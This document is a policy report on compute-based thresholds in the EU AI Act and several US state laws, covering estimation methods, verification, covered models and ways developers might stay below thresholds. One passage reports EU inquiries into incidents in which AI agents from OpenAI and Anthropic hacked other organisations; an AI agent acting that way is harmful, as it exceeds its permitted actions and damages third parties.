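Erben and colleagues compare two estimates of the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which saw mostly texts of about 8,000 tokens. The simple estimate is 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and a detailed one that includes the extra work caused by long inputs is 4.06 × 10^25. The difference would be larger for a model trained mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more, and they recommend a more detailed formula for such models.

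The Commission's test for when the simple formula is safe to use appears to contain a mistake. It requires the number of parameters to be well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. For an input of a million tokens, that threshold is about 83,000 parameters, which any modern language model exceeds many thousands of times over. The 2020 scaling-law paper that the Commission cites instead applies the condition to the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. Width is typically in the thousands, so long inputs can fail that test.

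### Why precision doesn't change the count

All operations count equally under the guidelines, whatever their floating-point precision. Developers can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the number of bits typically doubles the number of operations a chip can perform per second. A company training in 8-bit could therefore have twice the total of one training in 16-bit on the same chips for the same time.

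The Commission doesn't explain the rule, but Erben and colleagues give a good reason for it: among models trained with the same number of operations, precision makes only a marginal difference to capability. A discount for low precision would therefore let a developer lower its total without making the model much weaker.

A provider using the hardware-based method has to use the chip's peak speed for the number format it trained in. If it trained in 8-bit but calculated with the chip's 16-bit speed, it would report about half the true total. When a chip handles two formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smaller format, which may overestimate the total.

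Their treatment of extremely low precision is less convincing. They suggest that for models with 1-bit parameters, the 6 in 6PD could fall to 0.16, because the arithmetic uses about 38 times less energy. But an operation that uses less energy is still one operation. A provider that applied this reduction could report a run of 10^26 operations as 2.6 × 10^24, which would be hard to defend under the Commission's rule.

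### A 30% margin around the threshold

The estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. If a provider estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. An estimate below the threshold is acceptable only if the true total is below 1.3 × 10^25.

The 30% margin doesn't allow a provider to report less than its best estimate. A company whose best estimate is 1.17 × 10^25 can't report 9 × 10^24 on the grounds that the difference is within the permitted error. The margin also doesn't move the threshold, since the Act's presumption depends on the computation used and not on the estimate.

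The European Commission also expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties. An estimate of 9 × 10^24 with a documented range up to 1.17 × 10^25 could by itself make passing the threshold "reasonably likely", which would require the provider to notify the Commission. Neither American state sets a permitted margin of error that developers can rely on if they underestimate.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information for both, and found an average gap of 1.4 times, with a standard deviation of 0.68. These developers were unusually open about their training, so the gap may differ for companies that publish little.

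Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both estimates and that the regulator use the geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together. Suppose one method gives 8.5 × 10^24 and the other 1.19 × 10^25, a gap of exactly 1.4:

√(8.5 × 10^24 × 1.19 × 10^25) ≈ 1.006 × 10^25 FLOP

This model would just pass the threshold. But the study's annex recommends the harmonic mean, which gives 9.9 × 10^24 and leaves the model below the threshold. The inconsistency seems to be an editing error, since the main text argues only for the geometric mean.

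Averaging makes sense if both methods measure the same thing with some random error. But if the hardware estimate is higher because the chips also ran evaluations or recomputed activations, which the EU count excludes, the provider should subtract that work instead of averaging. The Commission did not adopt the proposal and accepts a single estimate by either method.

### Checking a declared figure

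The easiest check that Erben and colleagues describe is to compare several estimates of the same run. An official could request the inputs to both formulas and add a third estimate based on energy use. At half speed, 10^25 operations take about 5.6 million H100-hours. Each chip is rated at 700 watts, so the run would use about 4 gigawatt-hours, before cooling and other equipment. A company that reported 5 × 10^24 operations and 8 gigawatt-hours for the same run would need to explain why it used about four times as much energy as this estimate implies.

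Erben and colleagues admit that this wouldn't catch a provider that falsified all its records consistently, because every input comes from the provider. Honest estimates can also differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of a breach, which could expose a run of 10^26 declared as 9 × 10^24, but not a run of 1.5 × 10^25 declared as the same figure.

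Cloud companies could supply independent evidence, because they already track their customers' usage for billing and performance monitoring. Records of how many chips a customer rented, for how long and how the chips were connected would give an upper limit on the size of its training run. More detailed data, such as the traffic between chips, could help distinguish training a model from serving it to users.

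The study describes several obstacles to using this evidence. The AI developer and the cloud company may be closely linked, or may be the same company. A developer could split its training among several cloud companies. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and the Commission's legal right to obtain such data is unclear. As an alternative, Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for records to support the compute figures they report.

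Hardware records also fit the EU's definition poorly. They show how long the chips ran, but not which operations went into rejected synthetic data, a reward model or a failed experiment, and the guidelines treat these differently. For this reason, Erben and colleagues warned against definitions that exclude particular techniques. A provider could run excluded work on separate chips to keep the records apart, but this might slow training.

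### Finding runs nobody declared

A regulator looking for an undeclared training run has no reported figure to check, so it has to look for companies capable of such a run. Governments could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent more than a set amount of compute, much as banks identify their customers to prevent money laundering. They could also map large computing clusters using company announcements, chip sales, electricity use and satellite images.

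Such a map would list candidates but wouldn't show what they had trained, so it is more useful for ruling companies out. Erben and colleagues mention Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. Running together at half speed, those chips would perform 10^25 operations in about 16 hours. A company with that many could fit an undeclared run between other jobs without changing the size of its cluster.

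A regulator could also estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, since models trained with more compute tend to perform better. It could then investigate any model that scores unusually well for its declared compute. This would require only access to the model. But better data, more efficient methods and distillation also raise scores, so honest developers who use them would attract suspicion too, and an unusually high score would be weak evidence of a breach.

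Employees may be the best source on deliberate concealment, because many people work on a large training run and some of them know how the company calculated its total. The Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes that the AI Office has also launched a whistleblower tool and a complaint tool.

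The most reliable option in the study would be chips that record their own activity for inspectors. Erben and colleagues say the technology isn't available yet and would need cooperation from governments, chip makers and cloud companies around the world. They conclude that comprehensive checking is probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements. This problem would matter more for a cap agreed between states.

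### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can request documents and information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that these powers apply wherever the provider is based, and that refusing an information request can itself lead to a fine.

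The Commission may also fine a provider for a false compute figure if the provider intentionally or negligently "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. A careful estimate that later proves to be 20% too low would probably not lead to a fine, because it is within the Commission's own margin of error. Leaving out a known stage of training would be much harder to excuse.

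A newer implementing regulation on model evaluations and fines took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a Commission decision demanding access to a model must specify the technical means, conditions and time limit, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. Commenting on the draft, the law firm CMS wrote that access could extend to source code, model weights and the infrastructure hosting the model.

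An official with access to a model's weights can count its parameters, but that gives only one of the two inputs to the 6PD formula. The official can't tell from the weights how many tokens the model was trained on or how many rollouts the developer threw away. Those numbers have to come from training logs and dataset records, so for checking compute, the power to request documents matters more than the power to test the model.

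The Commission unit responsible for this work has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to increase that to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item. The unit's staff also handle safety testing, security and incidents, so they are unlikely to recalculate the compute for many training runs.

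Mätzler writes that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and says that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, since his firm works for providers.

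The Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had hacked other organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Office's requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The Office had found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

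None of these accounts mentions compute, and no public challenge to a provider's compute figure was known by early December 2026. The Commission keeps such exchanges confidential, so it may have raised the subject in private. But Brando Benifei, one of the members of the European Parliament who led work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of even the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. An undercounted training run would attract far less attention than a hack, and its developer would have no reason to announce it.

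## Which models do the thresholds catch, and how are the numbers updated?

Nobody outside the AI companies can count the covered models exactly. Regulators publish no compute figures, so outsiders estimate each model's training compute from what its developer has disclosed. These estimates are often off by a factor of two or more, so they are least useful for models near a threshold.

### How many models pass each threshold?

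By June 2025, the research institute Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models, from 12 developers, that it believed had passed 10^25 operations. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first, in March 2023. Epoch estimated that far fewer models had passed 10^26, including xAI's Grok 3.

The number of models above a fixed threshold keeps growing, because new models pass it and earlier ones still count. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning extrapolated from past growth and estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 FLOP, with 90% confidence in each range.

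The forecast for 10^26 may be too high. Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong who estimates training runs from public information, had put the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Kaplan's post he considered a figure four times lower, in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Two guesses explain most of the difference. Nesov had assumed 650 billion parameters active for each token, and 120 training tokens per active parameter:

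6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × 120 × (6.5 × 10^11) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

He now thinks 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter more likely:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × 60 × (4.5 × 10^11) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

Each change roughly halves the total, and outsiders can't observe either number. Nesov also now guesses that Anthropic trained in 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit, which would mean fewer operations from the same chips. If errors of this size are common, an outside estimate of 3 × 10^26 doesn't establish that a model has passed the American threshold.

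### What Anthropic's figure means for SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under California's SB 53 or New York's amended RAISE Act, even if it is among the most capable in the world. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anthropic wouldn't have to publish a transparency report before releasing such a model, and it probably wouldn't have to report critical safety incidents involving it.

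Anthropic may still be a frontier developer. Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, so some could be above 10^26, and Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably are. Even one such model would bring its developer under both laws. But a rival that reached the same capabilities without ever carrying out or planning a training run above 10^26 would have no duties under either.

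According to backslashN, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has clarified that Kaplan's figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. The figure is therefore closer to the cumulative total used in the two laws than to a count of pre-training alone.

It is less clear whether the figure includes rollouts, which probably count in both states. In the invented model used earlier, rollouts added about 8% to the compute for parameter updates, so leaving them out could change whether a model crosses the threshold only if its figure is just below it. Kaplan wrote that many of the Claude models used "considerably less" than 10^26.

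The way developers update models could make a bigger difference. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, then three updates that each add 2 × 10^25. Cumulative counting makes the last release a frontier model, at 1.1 × 10^26, but a company that counted only the new training in each release would miss this. Nesov infers from published training curves that Anthropic and OpenAI probably both extend existing models this way. There is no evidence that Anthropic counted its models wrongly, but a per-model figure can be compared with the legal threshold only if it includes the compute used to train earlier versions.

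The EU's AI Act, which is in force, covers many more of these models because its threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations. A model trained with 7.3 × 10^25 operations is more than seven times the threshold, and no reasonable way of counting rollouts or synthetic data would bring it below.

### What training compute misses

Kaplan explains the low figures by saying that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains in capability than extra compute has. Critics of compute thresholds had predicted this problem. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. She expected that thresholds in their existing form would not reduce risk.

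One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller models outperformed within a year, including the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. The two models differ less in compute than in size, because Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. The usual formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama, so Llama did better with less than a twentieth of the parameters and about a fifth of the compute.

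Epoch AI measures such gains by combining a capability index with data on training compute, which separates the effect of better software from the effect of more compute. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithms became about six times more efficient each year. If the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of six a year, it falls tenfold in

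log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.3 years

At that rate, a model trained with just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations could match one that needed 10^26 about fifteen months earlier. If efficiency tripled each year instead, the same tenfold reduction would take a little over two years.

Modern models can also improve their results without more training by working through a problem at length before answering. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10^16 to write 100,000. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the shorter one can't, but the model's training compute is the same either way. None of the laws counts operations used to answer customers.

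Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rapid growth in the compute used to run deployed models would derail governance by training compute thresholds. He thought the effects would be less clear if developers used the extra reasoning during training instead. The EU's cumulative count, and probably the American ones, would include much of the compute used for this reasoning in training, because the model's attempts would be rollouts or private synthetic data.

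Distillation could also explain why some Claude models fall below 10^26, because the American laws don't appear to count the teacher model's compute. Nesov suggests that Anthropic may have made Claude Opus 4.8 partly by distilling the larger Mythos 5.

Kaplan also discusses pre-training loss, a model's average error when predicting text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies set limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a compute total, loss would reflect gains from better pre-training algorithms. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A cumulative compute count includes reinforcement learning but doesn't reflect efficiency. Loss would also be awkward as a legal trigger, because it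 depends on the text used to measure it and, before training, a developer can only forecast it.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism. Heim and Koessler support using compute only as a filter before capability tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request after he vetoed SB 1047, also favoured combining compute with other measures for most regulatory purposes.

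If a threshold covers a harmless model, later tests can show that the model is weak, and the regulator can then release its developer from the heavier duties. But tests can't correct the opposite mistake, because a dangerous model that the threshold misses never undergoes them. Efficiency gains, run-time reasoning and distillation all cause mistakes of this second kind. A threshold used as a first filter should therefore be low, or the regulator should have another way to cover models below it.

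The EU's threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York, and the Commission can designate individual models below it. In the two states, no official can apply the law to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however well it performs. Compute there also determines whether a developer has any duties at all, not just which models are selected for testing.

Hooker suggested replacing fixed thresholds with ones that move as models change, and combining compute with other indicators of risk. Kumar and Manning tested a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number passing a fixed threshold would rise every year.

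A moving threshold would keep a regulator's workload steady, but it would depend on the size of a competitor's largest run, which is often secret. It could also exempt the most efficient developers. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pre-training run might take 1.5 × 10^27 operations. If it did, the moving threshold would rise to at least 1.5 × 10^26, and frontier models such as most of the 2026 Claude releases would fall below it.

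### Should the numbers go up or down?

Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what it is meant to identify. A threshold meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger should fall as algorithms improve. At the sixfold annual rate, a threshold of 10^26 operations would fall to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. A threshold meant to cover only the few most advanced models should rise as those models use more compute, or it will gradually take in models that are no longer near the frontier.

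The AI Act mixes the two aims. The Commission is supposed to adjust the threshold for developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because compute gets cheaper and more companies can train models above a fixed threshold. The Act also defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to move the threshold as those models change.

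Erben and colleagues advised the Commission to raise the EU threshold to 10^26. The regulator's limited capacity is a good reason to do so. Under Kumar and Manning's forecast, the Commission's 36-person unit would have roughly three to eight models above 10^25 per person by the end of 2028, but only one to four per person above 10^26.

The difference in workload would be smaller, because companies withdraw old models and a provider can use the same safety framework for several. Epoch's 30 or so models in June 2025 came from only 12 developers, and the number of developers is a better guide to how many organisations the unit must supervise.

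Kaplan's figures considerably weaken the case for 10^26. At that threshold, the Act would no longer presume that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had systemic risk, although some of them advanced the frontier. The Commission would have to designate such models one by one, which would use up some of the staff time saved by raising the threshold. An intermediate threshold such as 3 × 10^25 might work better, because it would exclude models trained with about as much compute as GPT-4, which Epoch put at about 2 × 10^25, and still cover a model trained with the amount Nesov now guesses for Opus 4.

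Commentators on California's law have disagreed in similar ways. Orrick warned of "scope creep", in which cheaper computing and continued investment bring more developers above the fixed threshold. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps updating its definition of "frontier" as new firms become more capable. Both assume the law will eventually cover too much, but Kaplan's figures suggest it already covers too little.

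On 7 December 2026, California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower the threshold in SB 53 from 10^26 to 10^25, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*. The bill would also place independent evaluators inside companies and strengthen enforcement. It has not become law, so SB 53's threshold remains 10^26. Mowshowitz supports the bill but expects its technical problems to need fixing.

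If AB 1 passed and the Commission followed the advice of Erben and colleagues, California and the EU would swap thresholds. Lowering California's threshold tenfold would strain officials there less than you might expect, as long as the heaviest duties still applied only to companies with large revenues.

AB 1 also makes the choice of threshold more important, because its duties go well beyond SB 53's reports. The bill follows recommendations announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) for state safety standards, independent testing throughout development and emergency shutdown powers. Under such a law, a company just above the threshold would face substantial costs, while a dangerous model just below it would be exempt from the standards, testing and shutdown powers as well as the reporting.

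### Who can change the numbers?

| Route | Who decides | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | The threshold for all providers, and additional benchmarks |
| EU designation | The Commission | The status of one model, whatever its compute |
| EU rebuttal | The Commission, on a provider's arguments | The status of one model above the threshold |
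| California's annual review, under SB 53 (in force) | The Department of Technology recommends; the legislature decides | Any of the law's three main definitions |
| New York, under the RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The legislature and the governor | The threshold, by ordinary amendment |

A delegated act is a measure that the European Commission adopts under powers a law gives it. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but lets it judge when that is. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. This process is much faster than amending the Act.

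The Commission had not used its power to change the threshold by July 2026, when the consolidated text still gave 10^25 FLOP. Its guidelines can't change the number. Article 53 separately lets it adopt binding methods for calculating the compute figure in providers' technical documentation. Those methods could settle disputes about how to estimate compute without changing the threshold.

In the meantime, the Commission can correct the threshold for individual models by designating them. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Act's criteria include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and its number of users. Another criterion is a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

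These criteria would suit a distilled model that took little compute to train but has strong test results. But designation is slower than an automatic threshold, because officials must first notice the model and gather evidence about it. After the decision, a provider must wait at least six months to ask for a reassessment. Providers of models above the threshold can try to rebut their classification.

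California has no comparable procedure for individual models. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Legislators removed that power in response to opponents, according to a later analysis (California Assembly, 2025). The vetoed SB 1047 had included an even broader power.

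The law still requires the California Department of Technology to make a yearly recommendation, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The department must assess whether each definition continues to fit its purpose. "Frontier model" is meant to cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" is meant to cover companies at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" is meant to cover those with ample resources.

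Besides the three practical tests described earlier (early determination, simplicity and outside verification), the department must consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, as well as similar thresholds in international standards and federal law. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow. Executive Order 14110 was the most obvious candidate for a federal definition to align with, but it has been revoked.

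These criteria conflict when choosing between the 10^26 threshold and a capability test. Kaplan's figures are direct evidence that the present definition misses models at the frontier. A capability test would identify those models better, but developers couldn't apply it before training. A lower compute threshold would cover them, and developers could still calculate their totals in advance, so it satisfies the criteria better than abandoning compute would. It wouldn't help outsiders verify those totals unless the state also required developers to disclose them.

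The department said it would review only public input received before 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's post, but it can still consider the post because the statute directs it to assess "recent evidence and developments". A recommendation to lower the threshold would have no legal effect until the legislature acted. A bill that California's legislature passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless it passes as an urgency measure. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by more than 80% in the year between the first report and January 2028.

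In New York, probably only another law can change the threshold, even though the new state office can write rules. Legislators can move quickly when the governor agrees, as they did when they replaced most of the RAISE Act within about three months of its signing. But if California passed AB 1 and New York did nothing, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be a frontier model in only one of the two states, and the common standard Governor Hochul wanted would end.

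## Can a developer avoid the laws by choosing where or how it trains?

Moving a training run to another country does little to avoid these laws, because most of them depend on where a developer offers or uses its model, or where it does business. A developer can avoid a law by keeping its model out of that market, but it then loses its customers there. It can also organise training so that the total compute stays below a threshold, though the laws differ in how much of this they allow.

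### Where the developer offers the model

The EU's AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. In its non-binding guidelines, the European Commission lists many ways to do this, including a download, a cloud service, a copy installed on a customer's machines, a chatbot website and a phone app. None depends on where the chips are. A company that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP in Texas and sold access to the model in France would have the same duties as one that trained in France. It would also have to appoint a representative in the EU before release.

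Selling through another company doesn't avoid the Act either. Suppose a developer supplies its model only to an American software company, which builds it into a product and sells that product in Germany. The Commission treats the model as being on the EU market once the product is, and treats the original developer as the model's provider. The developer can prevent this by ruling out use of the model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its use in products meant for the EU. If the software company sells the product there anyway, it becomes the provider, although it may have no way to calculate how much compute went into the model.

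The amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, according to the New York State Senate's text. To avoid the act, a developer would have to keep all three activities out of the state. Serving New Yorkers from a data centre in Texas would still count as deploying the model in New York. A developer with no New York customers would also be covered if a research team in Manhattan helped build the model, or if its staff there used it.

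California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't mention location in its definition of a frontier developer. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, concludes that the California, New York and Illinois laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. A California court would probably look for some connection with the state, such as customers, staff or offices. Several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California, so they would not avoid the law by training elsewhere.

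### Models used only inside the company

The EU rules can cover a model even if it is never released to customers. The Commission also treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The rules would therefore cover a lender that used an unreleased model to assess loan applications from Spain, but probably not a laboratory outside the EU that used one only for research.

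An unreleased model that writes the software for a product sold in Europe is harder to classify. The model may be essential to making the product but play no part in running it, and the guidelines don't specify whether "providing" a product includes making it.

New York's law covers internal use more directly, by requiring large frontier developers to send risk summaries to the state. A company that never released its most powerful model would therefore still be subject to the law, though it would not have to publish the transparency report.

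### South Korea, Illinois and Connecticut

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026. The decree sets a threshold of 10^26 or more cumulative floating-point operations, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). To be covered, a system must also use cutting-edge technology and be likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights. A company that provides such a system must assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its lifecycle and send the results to the science ministry.

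Because all three conditions must hold, a developer whose model exceeds 10^26 can still argue it has no duties. In January 2026 the Korean government believed no existing model qualified, according to Slashdot's news summary *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. Officials may have doubted outside estimates that a few models had passed 10^26, or thought those models failed one of the other conditions.

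Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the act covers foreign companies whose AI systems may affect users in the country. These companies must also appoint a local representative if they reach any one of three thresholds. The US International Trade Administration's guide, *South Korea AI Basic Act*, lists these as total annual revenue of about $662 million (1 trillion won), AI revenue of about $6.6 million, or a million daily users in Korea. Failing to appoint a representative can bring a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry has deferred most investigations and fines for at least a year, so companies currently have little reason to go to much trouble to avoid the act.

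Illinois and Connecticut both enacted thresholds of 10^26 operations in 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July, despite the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

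An earlier version of the bill, the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, counts compute the same way California and New York do. It would give auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, but only developers that already count as large frontier developers would have to hire one. A company that wrongly put its total at 9.6 × 10^25, below the threshold, would not have to hire an auditor who could correct the figure.

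A company that does business in Connecticut can't avoid the state's law by training elsewhere or by never releasing the model. The law has applied since 1 October 2026 and covers any person "doing business in the state" who uses, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a foundation model (Connecticut General Assembly, *An Act Concerning Online Safety*, 2026). Intending to train such a model is enough, whereas the laws in California and New York apply only once training has begun.

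However, Connecticut's frontier-model duties are light. Davis Polk's *Connecticut’s AI legislation* notes that developers have to protect whistleblowers but don't have to publish anything, and the maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation.

| Law and status | What brings a developer or model within it | Does training elsewhere avoid it? | Does withholding the model avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Placing the model on the EU market | No | Yes, unless the company's internal use counts |
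| California SB 53 (in force) | No location in the definition; probably users, staff or offices in the state | Probably not | Not for a company based there |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developing, deploying or operating the model partly in the state | Not by itself | Only if no one develops or uses it in the state |
| Illinois act (from 1 January 2027) | Similar wording to New York's, but only for the disclosure statement in the engrossed text | Not by itself | Unclear |
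| Connecticut act (in force since 1 October 2026) | Doing business in the state | No | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force, most fines deferred) | Effects on users or the market in Korea | No | Probably |

### Federal proposals and state laws

A federal law could override these state rules, but Congress hasn't passed one. By 17 September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

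The main proposals have also moved away from overriding (pre-empting) state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act followed in July, with uniform national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By December, none of the three leading proposals, which included a revised FRONTIER Act, would pre-empt stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

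All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. They differ in when and to whom their duties apply:

- **The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive. In the July version, duties varied with the size of the developer.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Approval for release wouldn't by itself cover a model that stays inside the company.
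- **The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) dates the outline to 19 November.

The definitions in these proposals could still change. Unless Congress passes one of the proposals, the states' definitions determine which American developers have duties.

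In December 2025 the White House tried to pre-empt state AI laws without Congress by directing the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models. The law firm Crowell & Moring doubts that such a standard would survive in court unless Congress had clearly delegated the power to set it. A later executive order created a voluntary scheme for frontier models but set no compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers.

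Federal rules could replace part of the state system even without pre-emption. New York's new office may let developers meet their incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. Illinois has a similar provision but also requires the federal standard to include independent audits.

### Keeping the total below the threshold

A developer can also stay in every market and try to keep its compute total down. The table covers the EU, California and New York. The entries for the two states rely on the readings of their laws judged most likely in earlier sections.

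| Method | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping just below the threshold | Possible, but the Commission can designate the model | Possible |
| Splitting the work between cooperating companies | Mostly closed | Mostly closed in New York, unclear in California |
| Starting from another company's open weights | Possible up to a third of the original compute | Possible |
| Distilling a larger model | Partly closed, because generating private training data counts | Possible |
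| Publishing synthetic data | Possible | Unnecessary, because generating the data probably doesn't count |
| Using more compute at run time | Possible, but the Commission can designate the model | Possible |

**Stopping just below the threshold** costs little if the developer was going to pass it only narrowly. Cutting a run from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to 9.9 × 10^25 saves 10% of the compute. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, better methods would make up for that reduction in

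log(1 / 0.9) / log 6 ≈ 0.06 years

or about three weeks. A developer that had planned to use 3 × 10^26 would need more than seven months to catch up, which is a long time to fall behind competitors. This method is therefore mainly attractive to developers already close to the threshold.

**Splitting the work** between companies is risky if they are cooperating. In the EU, the company that commissions and markets the model is the provider, however many contractors did the training. New York's law and the engrossed Illinois text both refer to groups acting in concert, but Connecticut's definition of "person" does not. Two companies that each supplied 6 × 10^25 operations would therefore have a better argument in Connecticut that their compute shouldn't be added together, unless they had formed a partnership or another joint entity.

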